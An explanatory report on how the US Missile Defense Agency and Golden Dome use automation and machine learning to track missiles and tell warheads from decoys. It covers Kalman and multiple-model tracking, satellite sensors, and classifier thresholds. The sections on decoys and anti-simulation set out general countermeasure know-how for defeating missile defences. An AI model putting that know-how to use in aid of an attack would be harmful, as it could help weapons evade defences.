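# Artificial Intelligence in Missile Defence and the Missile Defense Agency's Funding of Autonomous Tracking and Targeting

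## Missile defence, artificial intelligence and autonomy: the basics

Missile defence is the detection, tracking and destruction of missiles in flight. The United States has pursued it seriously since the 1950s, at first against Soviet nuclear missiles and later against smaller arsenals such as North Korea's. The main developer today is the Missile Defense Agency (MDA), a Pentagon organisation that develops and tests radars, interceptors (missiles that destroy other missiles, usually by hitting them) and the software that connects the two. Since 2025 it has also worked on Golden Dome, a planned shield for the whole country. Pentagon officials want artificial intelligence (AI) to take over some of the work that crews and conventional programs do now, such as sorting the objects that sensors detect and matching interceptors to them, mainly, they argue, because a missile leaves so little time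 to respond.

### One missile from launch to impact

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket with a range of more than 5,500 km. Its engines burn only at the start of the flight, and then the payload coasts. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) gives the example of a North Korean missile aimed at Boston, about 11,000 km away, which would arrive in about 40 minutes.

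The boost phase, when the engines are burning, lasts three to five minutes for most current ICBMs. The study group put the burn time of North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 at 289 seconds and that of the newer, solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 at about 170 seconds. The exhaust is bright enough for infrared satellites to detect, and the missile has not yet released its warhead or any decoys. On the path to Boston that takes the least energy, the missile would be travelling at roughly 7 km per second when its engines cut off, some twenty times the speed of sound. No American interceptor can reach a missile in this phase. The proposed options are interceptors carried by drones or aircraft close to the launch site, and interceptors stationed in orbit.

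Next, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes in the midcourse phase. It climbs to more than 1,000 km, slows to a little under 6 km per second at the top and speeds up again as it falls. The spent final stage, scraps of insulation and any decoys coast along with it, and telling them apart is called discrimination. The engines are off and no longer produce a bright plume, so ground and sea radars do most of the sensing. The newest is the Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska, which the Space Force took over from the MDA in February 2026. A large floating radar in the Pacific and several older early-warning radars also contribute. The two American systems that can attempt an intercept in this phase are Ground-based Midcourse Defense and, with less certainty, the Navy's Aegis ships.

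In the terminal phase, the warhead enters the atmosphere about 100 km up, back at a speed of about 7 km per second, and reaches the ground less than a minute later. Air resistance slows light decoys sooner than heavy warheads, which helps radar tell them apart, but by then there is almost no time to act. A terminal interceptor must be based very close to whatever it protects. The United States has terminal defences against shorter-range missiles, whose warheads fall more slowly, but only proposals for adapting one of these defences to ICBMs.

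### The main American systems

Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) is the only system the United States has deployed to protect its mainland from ICBMs. It has had 44 interceptors, based in silos in Alaska and California, since 2017. Aegis is a radar and weapon system on Navy ships and at two land sites in Europe, and its Standard Missile-3 collides with ballistic missiles above the atmosphere. Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) is a transportable Army battery that hits short-, medium- and intermediate-range missiles as they descend, inside or just outside the atmosphere. Patriot, also an Army system, covers a smaller area at lower altitude and can fire at aircraft and cruise missiles as well as short-range ballistic missiles. A software network called Command and Control, Battle Management and Communications (C2BMC) links these systems so that one battery can fire using another's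 radar data.

Aegis doesn't fit neatly in the list because its Standard Missile-3 Block IIA was designed for medium- and intermediate-range targets. The Department of Defense's *Layered Homeland Missile Defense* said only that a modified version might be able to intercept an ICBM warhead late in midcourse. In a 2020 test, a Block IIA intercepted an ICBM-class target.

THAAD, Aegis and Patriot have all been used in combat. According to the Missile Defense Agency, THAAD made its first combat intercept in January 2022, in the United Arab Emirates, and Aegis's Standard Missile-3 made its first in 2024, during Iran's attack on Israel. The targets were shorter-range missiles with conventional warheads. Nobody has yet had to stop an ICBM in war, and the American Physical Society group concluded that no system had yet proved effective against a realistic ICBM attack.

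### Gliders and cruise missiles

A hypersonic glide vehicle goes up on a rocket, so infrared satellites can see its launch like any other. It then drops back into the upper atmosphere and glides at more than five times the speed of sound, using lift to turn. GMD's interceptors, which work in space, cannot reach it there, and a ground radar sees it later than an ICBM warhead because its lower path keeps it below the horizon for longer. The bigger problem for the defender is that its path is harder to predict. A computer can work out where a coasting warhead will land once a radar has measured its position and velocity, but a glider may turn a minute after it is measured.

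General Michael Guetlein (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Missile Defense Activities*, told senators that China has fielded a hypersonic weapon, the DF-17, and that Russia has fielded the Avangard, which is launched on an ICBM. Defence against these weapons is at an early stage. In a 2025 test, the Aegis system detected and tracked a manoeuvring hypersonic target but only simulated firing at it. The MDA and Japan are developing an interceptor for the glide phase.

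A cruise missile is like a small pilotless jet. It flies under power the whole way, usually below the speed of sound, so it takes more than an hour to travel 1,000 km. Some newer ones are much faster, such as Russia's hypersonic Tsirkon. The difficulty is detecting a cruise missile, because it can fly low enough to stay below a ground radar's horizon until it is close. The Congressional Budget Office's *National Cruise Missile Defense* found that existing technology could shoot cruise missiles down, and that the cost came from having to cover a country the size of the United States.

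### Automation, autonomy, AI and machine learning

Officials and contractors use these four terms loosely, often two together, so a reader who wants to know what a piece of software does has to distinguish them.

Automation means that a machine performs a task by following fixed rules. The Missile Defense Agency says that in May 2024 two Navy ships detected satellites and reported their positions to the National Space Defense Center "without operators in the loop". The task and the form of its result were set in advance.

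Autonomy means that a machine selects its own actions. The MDA's Next Generation Interceptor, due in 2030 for the GMD silos, will carry several kill vehicles, which destroy targets by colliding with them. The agency's director, Lieutenant General Heath Collins (2026), told a House subcommittee that the interceptor can "autonomously engage and defeat multiple lethal objects". In space, software will have to assign those objects to the kill vehicles with no more than updates from the ground.

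Artificial intelligence is the broadest and vaguest of the terms. It covers software for tasks that usually need human judgement, such as recognising an object or drawing up a plan. Collins said that the MDA is building AI and machine learning into its network of sensors and weapons partly to plan which weapons to use against a large raid.

Machine learning is one way of making AI. Engineers supply examples, and an algorithm derives rules from them, so the engineers don't have to write the rules themselves. For instance, they might label radar returns from past flight tests as warhead, booster or debris, and train a program to sort new returns the same way. It is often hard to tell from public statements whether a given system works like this. In the summer of 2025 the MDA tested a feature it calls Advanced Object Classification on an early-warning radar in Alaska. Collins called the result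 "a huge success" but did not say whether engineers wrote the feature's rules or an algorithm learned them.

An autonomous weapon acts on its own, whether people wrote its rules or it learned them from data through machine learning. A system that uses machine learning need not be autonomous, since a learned classifier may only change the colour of a symbol on an operator's screen. Calling a system "AI" does not establish whether it is autonomous or uses machine learning. At a 2025 symposium, an Army space officer suggested using AI to count the missiles a launcher has fired and request more, which software could do with a counter and a threshold.

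Missile defence has always relied on fixed-rule automation, because nobody can steer one fast missile into another by hand. An ICBM warhead moves 60 or 70 km in the ten seconds that an operator might spend reading a screen. The Missile Defense Agency's *History Resources* date the first intercept of a dummy ICBM warhead to July 1962, by the Army's Nike Zeus missile, and the first demonstration of a direct collision to June 1984. Patriot and Aegis, which both entered service in the 1980s, have long had modes in which the computer can fire according to preset rules.

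Computers have long been part of the firing chain, but the Pentagon's recent plans address a larger problem and involve a different kind of software. *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025), a Defense One report, describes an August 2025 meeting in Huntsville, Alabama, where defence officials showed contractors slides that included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept". One attendee told the outlet that planners used to think about a handful of missiles, or a dozen or so, from North Korea or Iran. They now think about dozens or hundreds from Russia or China, and software can sort through those much faster than people can. Another attendee said a weakness in today's defences is that the armed services still coordinate much of their work by hand, under great time pressure, whenever they have to turn radars and other sensors towards a new threat.

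Missiles that manoeuvre add to the difficulty. Collins told Congress that defenders must assume every missile can change course in every phase of flight. If that is right, a program that only extends a ballistic curve is no longer enough, and there is a real argument for software that learns from data how such weapons behave. So far this is only an argument, and the officials in Huntsville did not explain what AI-enabled fire control would mean in practice or how much of the decision it would leave to a person.

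### The Missile Defense Agency

The MDA descends from the Strategic Defense Initiative, which President Ronald Reagan announced on television on 23 March 1983. The initiative was meant to find out whether the United States could defend itself against Soviet missiles without using nuclear weapons. In April 1984 the Pentagon set up an office for the programme and moved missile defence projects from several parts of the government into it.

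The programme's aim narrowed with the end of the Cold War. In January 1991, while Iraq was firing Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, President George H. W. Bush redirected it from stopping a massive Soviet attack to stopping limited strikes. Two years later the Clinton administration renamed the office the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization. According to the Arms Control Association's *BMDO Renamed 'Missile Defense Agency'*, the administration also shifted research from weapons in space to protecting troops abroad.

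Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld gave the Missile Defense Agency its present name in January 2002. That year the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement with Moscow that had limited missile defences. The Department of Defense's *DOD Establishes Missile Defense Agency* (2002) set out Rumsfeld's priorities, among them a layered system able to intercept missiles of every range in the boost, midcourse and terminal phases of flight. The agency had installed five interceptors at Fort Greely, Alaska, by the end of 2004, but more than two decades later the system still has no boost-phase layer.

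The Missile Defense Agency describes itself as a research, development and acquisition agency. It develops, tests and fields the missile defence system that the military's combatant commands rely on in war. Mature equipment tends to move to the armed services. THAAD, for example, is due to go to the Army in the current round of transfers.

The agency has a wider job in Golden Dome. Collins told the House that it is the designated lead for engineering, integration and testing across the whole architecture. The MDA works out how radars, satellites, interceptors and command software from different services and companies should fit together, connects them, and tests whether they work as one system. It also buys many of the parts. It plans to offer test opportunities at least once a quarter, partly to keep checking software as it changes. Any AI in the shield will therefore have to pass through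 the agency's integration work and tests, whichever service paid for it.

### Golden Dome

President Donald Trump began the programme on 27 January 2025 with Executive Order 14186, *The Iron Dome for America* (Federal Register, 2025). He later changed the name, partly to avoid confusion with Israel's Iron Dome, which stops short-range rockets. The order gave the Secretary of Defense 60 days to produce a design for defending the country against ballistic missiles, hypersonic weapons, modern cruise missiles and newer kinds of attack from the air. The design had to cover attacks by "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", meaning Russia and China as well as North Korea. According to the order, earlier policy had been only to stay ahead of rogue nations and of accidental or unauthorised launches. The wider aim means that the software must cope with far larger raids, and it is also the root of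 the dispute over nuclear deterrence.

Trump required the design to include large numbers of space-based interceptors to hit missiles in the boost phase, further defences for the end of a missile's flight, faster deployment of satellites that track hypersonic and ballistic missiles, and ways of defeating missiles before launch. The order does not mention artificial intelligence. Public discussion of AI in Golden Dome came later, in industry briefings, testimony to Congress and statements from the services. For example, Space Systems Command's *Space Force’s Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability* says that existing defences, new tracking satellites and advanced interceptors "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence" to counter modern missiles.

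For more than a year and a half, the Pentagon said little about how it would turn the order into a working system. Guetlein, the Space Force general who directs Golden Dome, gave the first public outline on 17 September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Under the plan he described, the Pentagon would connect existing systems by 2028 to protect against an attack by a rogue state and against "decapitation", a surprise strike on the country's leaders. By 2035 it would add newer technology, including directed energy (lasers and similar weapons), better sensing and communications, and what Guetlein called "quantum".

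The first stage is much narrower than the order. GMD is already meant to defend against a rogue state, and decapitation is a single kind of attack on a small number of places. The new work by 2028 would mostly be connecting the parts of the system, which is largely a software problem. In January, Guetlein put a basic command-and-control system first among his priorities for the next two years and the connection of interceptors to it second, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*. The Space Force also intends to demonstrate a space-based interceptor by 2028, although the contractors have yet to fly one.

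## Detecting launches and tracking missiles in flight

Before an interceptor can be aimed, sensors must find the missile and software must work out where it is going. Engineers distinguish three standards of data. Warning data show that someone has launched a missile, and roughly from where. Tracking data give repeated estimates of the missile's position and velocity, and so its course. Fire-control-quality data are tracks precise and recent enough to guide an interceptor to a hit. Josh Lovejoy of L3Harris, a company that builds tracking satellites, described the three as a "spectrum of technical requirements" in Breaking Defense's *SDA awards L3Harris, Sierra $1.75B for missile defense satellites* (2026).

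A warning centre can raise the alarm with a launch point that is several kilometres off, but an interceptor needs a much more accurate track. It makes its last corrections with its own sensor, which covers only a narrow cone. If the cone reaches one degree to either side, it spans less than 900 m each way at a distance of 50 km, so a track that is a kilometre off to one side will leave the target out of view. Old data also causes position errors. When a report arrives one second late, a glider flying at 3 km per second has already moved 3 km.

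### Heat seen from orbit

Warning satellites detect infrared light, which every warm object gives off. A large rocket's exhaust is a column of gas tens of metres long and well over 1,000°C, and it shines brightly at wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb. At those wavelengths the air blocks light from the warm ground, so the rocket appears as a bright point against a dark Earth once it has climbed through the thickest air. Cameras in geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up, can detect it.

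A hypersonic glider has no plume after it leaves its rocket. Friction with the air heats its skin, but the skin is small. If the glider shows the satellite one square metre of surface at 1,000 kelvin (about 730°C), that surface radiates about 57 kilowatts. If one camera pixel covers a square kilometre of ground at 15°C, that ground radiates about 390 megawatts, nearly 7,000 times as much. Filters help because hot objects emit a larger share of their energy at short wavelengths than the ground does. Between 3 and 5 micrometres, the glider would add roughly half a percent to the pixel's brightness, but the edge of a sunlit cloud can easily change it by more. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), a review of the field, attributes the difficulty of detecting small targets to their weak signal against clutter (the patchy background of cloud, land and sea)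 and their lack of recognisable shape or texture.

With the same optics, a satellite 1,000 km from the glider collects about 1,300 times as much of its light as one 36,000 km away, and each pixel covers less ground. But the closer satellite sees a much smaller part of the Earth, so the Pentagon is buying dozens of low-orbit satellites.

A single optical sensor in orbit cannot measure distance. It measures two angles, and the target could be anywhere along the line they define, as *Reference-Filter-Driven Transition Probabilities for IMM-Based Satellite Maneuver Detection* (2026) explains for the related task of watching other satellites. A second satellite provides a line from another direction, and the target is close to where the two lines cross. An error of 20 arcseconds (1/180 of a degree) in one of the angles shifts the line by about 100 m at a distance of 1,000 km.

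### How a tracker works

Each image yields scattered detections, most of them irrelevant. Tracking software links the detections that belong to the same missile, repeating the same steps for each new image. It is usually based on the Kalman filter, a method that the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. The filter stores an estimate of the missile's position and velocity, and the uncertainty of each.

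The loop begins with a prediction:

predicted position = last position + velocity × elapsed time

The uncertainty grows during this step because the velocity was only an estimate and the missile may have accelerated. Suppose the predicted position now has an uncertainty of 300 m, and a new measurement has an uncertainty of 100 m.

The software then decides which detection, if any, belongs to this missile, a step called association. The prediction and the measurement can both be wrong, so the expected mismatch is √(300² + 100²), or about 316 m. A common rule is to accept only detections within three times that distance of the prediction, here about 950 m. Engineers call this region a gate. When missiles fly close together, their gates overlap, so the software compares whole sets of pairings and chooses the set with the smallest total mismatch. A wrong choice can spoil two tracks, since each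 may be updated with the other missile's detections.

Once a detection has passed, the filter moves its estimate towards it. How far depends on a number called the gain:

gain = 300² ÷ (300² + 100²) = 0.9

new position = predicted position + gain × (measured position − predicted position)

If the detection lies 200 m to the left of the prediction, the estimate moves 180 m to the left, and its uncertainty falls to about 95 m. The filter corrects the velocity in the same way, using a separate gain.

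The weak point is the uncertainty used to calculate the gain. Had the software put the prediction's uncertainty at 50 m instead of 300, the gain would have been 0.2 and the estimate would have moved only 40 m. A filter that allows too little for unexpected acceleration therefore lags behind a missile that turns. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) describes a filter tracking an SR-71 spy plane as it banks. The typical error in direction was 77 arcseconds with a well-chosen allowance but 778 with one that was far too small, exceeding the mission's limit of 720. At a distance of 1,000 km, those errors come to about 375 m and 3.8 km.

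### A glider that turns

Take a glider that starts to turn at 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity. A tracker that assumes straight flight misses it by half the acceleration times the square of the time:

error = ½ × 20 × time²

The error is 10 m after one second, 1 km after 10 seconds and 9 km after 30 seconds. At 3 km per second, the glider would have turned by only about 11 degrees in those 30 seconds.

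With a detection every second, a well-tuned filter can follow this turn. A gap in the data is more dangerous, such as when the glider passes from one satellite's view to another's. After 10 seconds without a detection, the glider would be outside the 950 m gate of the earlier example. Unless the gate had widened enough, the software would discard the true detection and might open a second track for what looked like a new missile. Even without a gap, the interceptor has to fly to where the glider will be. If it needs another 30 seconds to get there, a straight-line forecast sends it to a point 9 km away from the glider.

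The standard remedy is to run several filters at once, each with its own model of motion, such as constant velocity, constant acceleration or a steady turn. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Guidance Law with Target Input Estimation* (2026) divides this method, called the interacting multiple model, into four steps. First, each filter restarts from a blend of all the filters' previous estimates. Second, it predicts and updates as usual. Third, the software raises the probability of the models whose predictions came closest to the detection. Fourth, it averages the filters' estimates, weighted by those probabilities.

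Suppose the software uses two models, straight flight and a turn, and gives the turn a probability of 10%. Engineers have set a 5% chance that the missile switches from one motion to the other between images, which raises the probability of a turn to 14% before the next image arrives. If the new detection fits the turning model eight times better than the straight one, the probability becomes (0.14 × 8) ÷ (0.14 × 8 + 0.86), or 57%. A second detection that favours the turn by the same ratio raises it to 91%.

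Switching between models seems to help with gliders. *Space-based deep learning multi-model tracking of hypersonic targets* (2026) notes that gliders may fly S-shaped or C-shaped paths around areas they need to avoid, and that a single filter cannot track these paths stably. In simulations, the algorithm in *Adaptive Variable Structure Interacting Multiple Model Tracking Algorithm for Hypersonic Glide Vehicle* cut the position error by nearly a third compared with a single model. But a switching tracker detects a turn only after it has begun, so the 9 km error returns if the glider turns just after the interceptor's last useful update.

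### Where machine learning enters

Nothing in the loop described so far requires machine learning. Researchers are adding it in several places, but the case for it is much stronger in some than in others.

The evidence for AI is strongest in clutter rejection. The sensors for one current generation of American tracking satellites have 64 million pixels (8,000 by 8,000), so a detector that wrongly flags one pixel in a million would produce 64 false detections in every image. *Beyond Motion Cues and Structural Sparsity* (2025) compared many detectors on infrared sequences in which the target filled about 0.06% of the image on average. Learned detectors consistently beat hand-built ones, and detectors that used several frames beat those that used one. Using several frames probably helps because false detections seldom line up from one frame to the next, as detections of a real missile do.

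The satellite's own motion makes clouds drift across the picture as if they were targets. *Decoupled Motion Representation Learning for Moving Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) trained one part of a network on the movement of the whole scene and another on local movement. In the examples it shows, the network avoided false alarms that other methods raised and still found faint targets.

Matching detections to targets becomes harder with many satellites. The Space Development Agency (SDA), the part of the Space Force that builds large networks of low-orbit satellites, gave the California company EpiSci a two-year, $1.6 million contract for AI software to find hypersonic missiles in satellite data. EpiSci's Samuel Hess told SpaceNews that the company still had to work out how to follow one target through different satellites' images and keep its track separate from those of airliners.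 EpiSci planned to test the software on simulated video from Raytheon, starting with one satellite and adding more. Researchers have also tackled the handover between satellites without machine learning. *Non-cooperative space multi-target passive tracking* used a statistical method, random finite sets, to combine direction-only measurements from spacecraft with limited views, and reported better accuracy in a simulation that included real hardware.

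A network can also decide how to blend the motion models. In *DIMM* (2026), Zha, Fan and colleagues trained one to set separate weights for each direction in space, so that the tracker could treat a target as accelerating sideways while climbing at a steady rate. On paths from a drone simulator, the mean squared error was 129 for a plain Kalman filter, 130 for a standard switching tracker and 1.5 for the new method. The gap is suspiciously large, because the switching tracker did no better than the single filter it is meant to improve on and so was probably a poor fit for the data. The best rival learned method already reached 1.7. The other tests used driving data and artificial paths, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would track missiles.

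Forecasting a manoeuvre before it happens would be the most valuable use, but the evidence for it is weak. *A Hypersonic Target Trajectory Prediction Method Based on EGNN and Transformer* (2025) reported a position error of 532 m on a simulated dataset from Northwestern Polytechnical University in China, 23.8% better than the next-best method. An unforeseen turn at 20 m/s² would produce the same error in about seven seconds. The method's velocity error was 268 m/s, which would add another 2.7 km of position error over ten seconds if uncorrected.

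*MSCNN-BiLSTM-AM* (2025) used simulated data from the same university and real flight data, and improved on the best existing method by 28.6% to 41.2%, with a height error of 49 m. The real data came from ADS-B, the system ordinary aircraft use to broadcast their positions. Airliners do not take evasive action, so good results on them are not evidence of how well the network would perform on gliders. The network kept working when 7% of the data were outliers and 8% were missing, which a missile tracker would also need to do.

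Some published claims fail a simple check. Baradaran (2025), in *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures*, trained three networks on a single simulated flight and described the result as highly accurate. The root-mean-square error was 3,330, in metres if the units match the rest of the paper, and the paper gave no other method's error for comparison. The simulated missile started at 5,100 m/s, and its position was calculated every tenth of a second. If the networks were predicting one step ahead, repeating the missile's last position would have given an error of only about 500 m. The equations let the missile rise and fall but not turn left or right.

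A deeper problem with training on simulated gliders is that the network learns the programmers' assumptions about how gliders turn, and an attacker can program different turns. But the attacker's choices are limited, because every turn slows the glider, its structure can withstand only so much force and heat, and it has to end up at a worthwhile target. A forecast can use those limits without relying on guesses about the attacker's intentions. *A self learning refined model and tracking for near space* (2026) takes a step in this direction by estimating the vehicle's aerodynamic behaviour as it flies, though its method was also tested only in simulation. At best, a defender can reasonably hope to predict a region where the glider is likely to be, which shrinks as the interceptor gets closer.

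American contractors are working on the same problem. The *Technology Agenda* for the August 2026 SMD Symposium in Huntsville listed a Booz Allen Hamilton talk on "Physics-Informed Long Horizon Trajectory Forecasting" and another on AI sensors for hypersonic tracking.

*Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) explains that operators have traditionally sent satellite data to the ground and combined it there. Processing the data in orbit is faster and depends less on ground stations, but the satellite's size, weight and power limit the computer it can carry. A 64-million-pixel camera that stores two bytes per pixel and takes one picture a second produces about a gigabit of data every second. If the satellite rejects the clutter itself, it only needs to transmit a short list of detections or tracks. Forecasting a path takes far less computing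 than processing the images, and the 532 m network has only 2.75 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

### The satellites in orbit and on order

The Missile Defense Agency's own contribution is the Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor (HBTSS). L3Harris and Northrop Grumman each built one prototype, and both prototypes went into orbit in February 2024, according to TWZ's *SM-6 missile closer to proving hypersonic weapon intercept capability*. Other satellites give the first alert, and HBTSS then follows the missile and passes its track to a weapon, according to Northrop Grumman's *Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor Satellites*. C4ISRNET's *Missile Defense Agency satellites track first hypersonic launch* (2024) reports that by June the prototypes had tracked their first hypersonic flight, made by one of the agency's test vehicles.

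Collins told Congress in April 2026 that HBTSS has proved it can supply fire-control-quality data, but gave no accuracy figures. The best public test of the claim is a March 2025 exercise in which an Aegis destroyer simulated an engagement against a hypersonic target. Sandia Lab News, published by the laboratory that developed the target, reported that the ship used integrated data from "space capabilities" passed through fire control. According to the official release on DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service, the flight only gave HBTSS an opportunity to collect data. Neither account shows that HBTSS measurements alone would have been good enough to guide a missile.

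The SDA is building the larger network, the Tracking Layer, in batches called tranches. Most of its satellites carry wide-view cameras, which find launches and follow missiles over a large area. A "missile defence" version has a medium-view camera that covers a smaller area but can produce fire-control data. Only six of the 54 satellites in Tranche 2, due for launch by April 2027, are the missile defence version, according to Breaking Defense. In December 2025, the SDA ordered 72 satellites for Tranche 3 for about $3.5 billion, with launches due in 2029 (Space Development Agency, 2025).

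In July 2026 the Space Development Agency ordered 36 more satellites on a faster schedule, for about $1.75 billion. L3Harris will build 18 missile-defence satellites resembling HBTSS, for up to $955 million, and Sierra Space will build 18 for warning and tracking, for up to $798 million. The agency wants worldwide stereo coverage, with at least two satellites watching any missile, and plans to send data straight from orbit to military users. Sierra Space's chief financial officer, Jeff Schrader, told Breaking Defense that the company was "utilizing software to provide fire control quality for tracking" and would reuse much of its existing design. He did not say whether that software uses machine learning.

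The 36 satellites should be available for launch by the end of 2028, the year Golden Dome's first stage is due. Even if they are on time, many may not be working in orbit until 2029. The programme has slipped before. Scully (2026), in *SpaceX Rocket Delivers Satellites for Military’s New Missile Warning/Tracking System*, described a July launch that followed a pause in deliveries. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has criticised the SDA for underestimating the risks of technical trouble, delay and higher costs, according to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome ‘affordability’ hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI*.

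The Space Force is also planning about 30 tracking satellites in medium orbit, where fewer satellites are needed to cover the whole Earth. The MDA plans to launch two prototypes of its Discriminating Space Sensor, which is meant to tell warheads from other objects, in 2029. Marcia Holmes, the deputy director for Golden Dome, told the Miami Space Summit that AI will help sort large amounts of data, Breaking Defense reported.

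### Project Maverick

The MDA plans to test a complete chain, from sensor to weapon, against a glider in 2027. In Project Maverick, a hypersonic glide vehicle will fly "up the East Coast" while several types of elevated sensors track it, according to budget documents described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Defense Agency Plans Counter-Hypersonic Test in Fiscal 2027*. The sensors will probably be on aircraft and satellites, according to the magazine. A computer system called a tactical battle manager will combine their data into one track so that a weapon can engage a target its own radar has not detected, which the military calls "engage on remote".

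Fusion gives more weight to the more precise measurement, as the Kalman update does. Two independent measurements of the same position, each good to 100 m, combine into one good to about 71 m. This improvement disappears if the sensors' positions or clocks are inconsistent. At 3 km per second, a clock error of a hundredth of a second shifts the glider's measured position by 30 m. Software can also count the same information twice, for instance when two incoming tracks both include data from one satellite. It then understates the uncertainty, which makes the Kalman gain too low and causes the filter to lag in a turn.

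The MDA has experience with simpler versions of this. Collins said the MDA's command network, C2BMC, combined satellite and ground data in the Middle East and let Aegis, THAAD and Israeli systems engage missiles far beyond the range of their own radars. Maverick would apply the idea to manoeuvring targets, for which a late or badly fused track has more serious consequences.

The budget documents don't identify the sensors or the weapon, or say whether anything will hit the glider. The interceptor designed for the glide phase is not due until 2031. Collins said in 2024 that any earlier defence would probably repurpose an existing weapon, so a live shot in 2027 would test how well good tracking can make up for an interceptor built for something else.

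## Telling warheads from decoys

A precise track shows where an object is going but not what it is. After an ICBM's engines stop, the software may be following dozens of objects, perhaps only one of them a warhead. According to the American Physical Society study group, the US National Academies in 2012 called discrimination, or picking out the warhead, the most formidable challenge in midcourse defence.

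### Why light and heavy objects travel together

Above the atmosphere, almost the only force acting on an object is gravity, which accelerates all objects equally whatever their mass. A 1 kg balloon and a 500 kg warhead that leave the rocket at the same velocity will therefore follow the same path for 20 minutes or more. If a spring pushes them apart at 1 m/s, they will be about 1.2 km apart after 20 minutes, but that distance depends on the spring and doesn't show which object is heavier.

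Decoys can be very light, so one missile can carry many. The American Physical Society group describes balloons of aluminium-coated plastic that can match a warhead's appearance to radar, infrared and visible-light sensors. An attacker can also break an ICBM's final stage into pieces, which could produce radar echoes similar to a warhead's. North Korea has already broken up a rocket stage on purpose.

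### Features that might separate them

A radar measures how strongly an object reflects its signal, which engineers call the radar cross-section. Shape, material and viewing angle affect it as much as size does, so a coated balloon can match a warhead. A radar with fine enough resolution can also measure an object's length:

smallest separation it can resolve = speed of light ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

Bandwidth is the range of frequencies in the pulse. A radar with a bandwidth of 1 GHz can resolve details 15 cm apart, enough to measure a warhead about a metre long. At 10 MHz it can only resolve details 15 m apart, so every object in the cloud appears as a point. Radars that work at higher frequencies can usually use more bandwidth, which is one reason to prefer the X-band, with wavelengths of about 3 cm, for discrimination.

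A warhead's wobble is harder to copy. Designers usually spin a warhead so that it enters the air nose first, and the axis of a spinning object tends to trace a small circle. This motion adds faint frequencies to the radar echo on either side of the main one. *Micro-UAV Detection and Classification from RF Fingerprints Using Machine Learning Techniques* (2019) describes how researchers use this "micro-Doppler" effect to tell small drones from birds. The frequency shift is twice the speed of the motion towards the radar divided by the wavelength, so a warhead's nose swinging towards the radar at 1 m/s produces a shift of 20 Hz at a wavelength of 10 cm but only 3 Hz at 70 cm. An attacker can change how fast a decoy wobbles by redistributing its mass, or can let the warhead tumble.

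Infrared sensors can estimate temperature by comparing brightness at different wavelengths. Suppose a balloon decoy and a warhead each have 3 m² of surface at 27°C and radiate half as well as a perfect emitter. Each would lose about 700 watts. Ignoring heat from the Sun and the Earth, the balloon would at first cool by about 0.7°C per second, while the warhead would cool by less than 2°C in 20 minutes. But a shiny coating that emits a tenth as much heat would cut the balloon's loss to 70 watts, which a small battery-powered heater could replace.

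Reentry into the atmosphere is the most reliable test because air slows light objects more than heavy ones. Two objects of the same size and shape meet the same drag at the same speed, so the 1 kg balloon slows 500 times as fast as the 500 kg warhead. The American Physical Society group estimates that the air strips away light decoys only in about the last ten seconds before the warhead explodes. As a countermeasure, some American decoy designs included small rockets to push the decoys deeper into the atmosphere, according to *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, a history from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

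### Disguising the warhead

An attacker can also make the warhead resemble a decoy, a technique called anti-simulation. In the simplest version, the attacker encloses the warhead in a balloon and releases it among similar empty balloons. The defender's sensors then measure the balloon's surface, so detailed knowledge of the bare warhead helps much less. The United States tested several types of enveloping balloon during the Cold War, according to CSIS.

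The balloons need not be identical. The American Physical Society group points out that an attacker could vary the shape, coating and mass distribution of every object so that the warhead does not stand out. If the warhead is inside a large balloon, the kill vehicle may hit the balloon without striking the warhead squarely enough to disable it. The kill vehicle's infrared sensor begins to detect the objects as points of light about a minute before impact and cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds, which leaves little time to determine what is inside the balloons.

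### A classifier at work

Discrimination software turns each object's measurements into a probability that the object is a warhead. Take a missile that releases one warhead and 20 decoys. Before any measurement, the odds that a given object is the warhead are 1 to 20. Suppose its wobble is four times as likely to come from a warhead as from a decoy, and its temperature five times as likely. If the two features are independent, the odds become:

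(1 ÷ 20) × 4 × 5 = 1

Engineers can set the expected wobble and temperature of warheads and decoys by hand or use machine learning. The current GMD kill vehicle compares the infrared light it detects with pre-programmed information about how the warhead should look.

Someone must then choose a threshold, the probability above which the system flags an object as a possible warhead. Suppose that at one threshold the classifier flags 95% of warheads (its detection rate) and 10% of decoys (its false-alarm rate). The average number of flagged objects is:

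0.95 × 1 + 0.10 × 20 = 2.95

An object the classifier flags is the warhead 32% of the time (0.95 ÷ 2.95), and the classifier misses the warhead 5% of the time. A commander who considers a 5% miss rate too dangerous can lower the threshold for flagging. If that raises the detection rate to 99% but the false alarm rate to 40%, the classifier flags about nine objects.

The American Physical Society group expects GMD to fire four or five interceptors at each object it cannot rule out as a warhead, so any decoy it cannot rule out uses up interceptors. The table is based on four per object.

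| Choice | Objects flagged | Chance a flagged object is the warhead | Chance of missing the warhead | Interceptors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at everything | 21 | 5% | 0% | 84 |
| 95% detection, 10% false alarms | about 3 | 32% | 5% | about 12 |
| 99% detection, 40% false alarms | about 9 | 11% | 1% | about 36 |

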